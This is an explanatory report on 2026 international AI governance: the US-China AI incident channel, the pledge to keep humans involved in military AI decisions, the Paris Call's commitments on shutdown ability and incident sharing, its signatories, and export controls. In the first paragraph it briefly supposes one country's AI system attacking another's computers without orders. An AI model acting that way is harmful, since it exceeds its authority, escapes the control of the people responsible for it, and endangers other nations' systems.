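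The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. The AI channel could prevent a misunderstanding if, for example, one country's AI system attacked the other's computers without orders, but it doesn't restrict what either country may build.

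After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer examines every target or that someone approves a long list without reading it. The understanding is broader than the one the two countries reached in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

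The Paris Call of 9 November, published by Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose known risks, support independent testing "where appropriate", and have a way of shutting down their models, even during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and both groups promise to share information about serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk.

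The Dutch government's list of signatories to the Paris Call has nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the meeting. The list therefore lacks the two countries that any limit on frontier AI would need.

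António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for international oversight of AI, but his appeals do not oblige any government to negotiate.

The strictest rules are export controls, which each government imposes and can change on its own. The United States restricts chip exports, and in 2026 it also applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, which kept the models off the market for weeks. China restricts exports of some AI technologies and added personalised recommendation technology to its list in August 2020. These controls bind companies, but the governments imposing them promise nothing to other countries. Unlike the nuclear suppliers' rules, the controls also don't reward a buyer for accepting limits on its own development.
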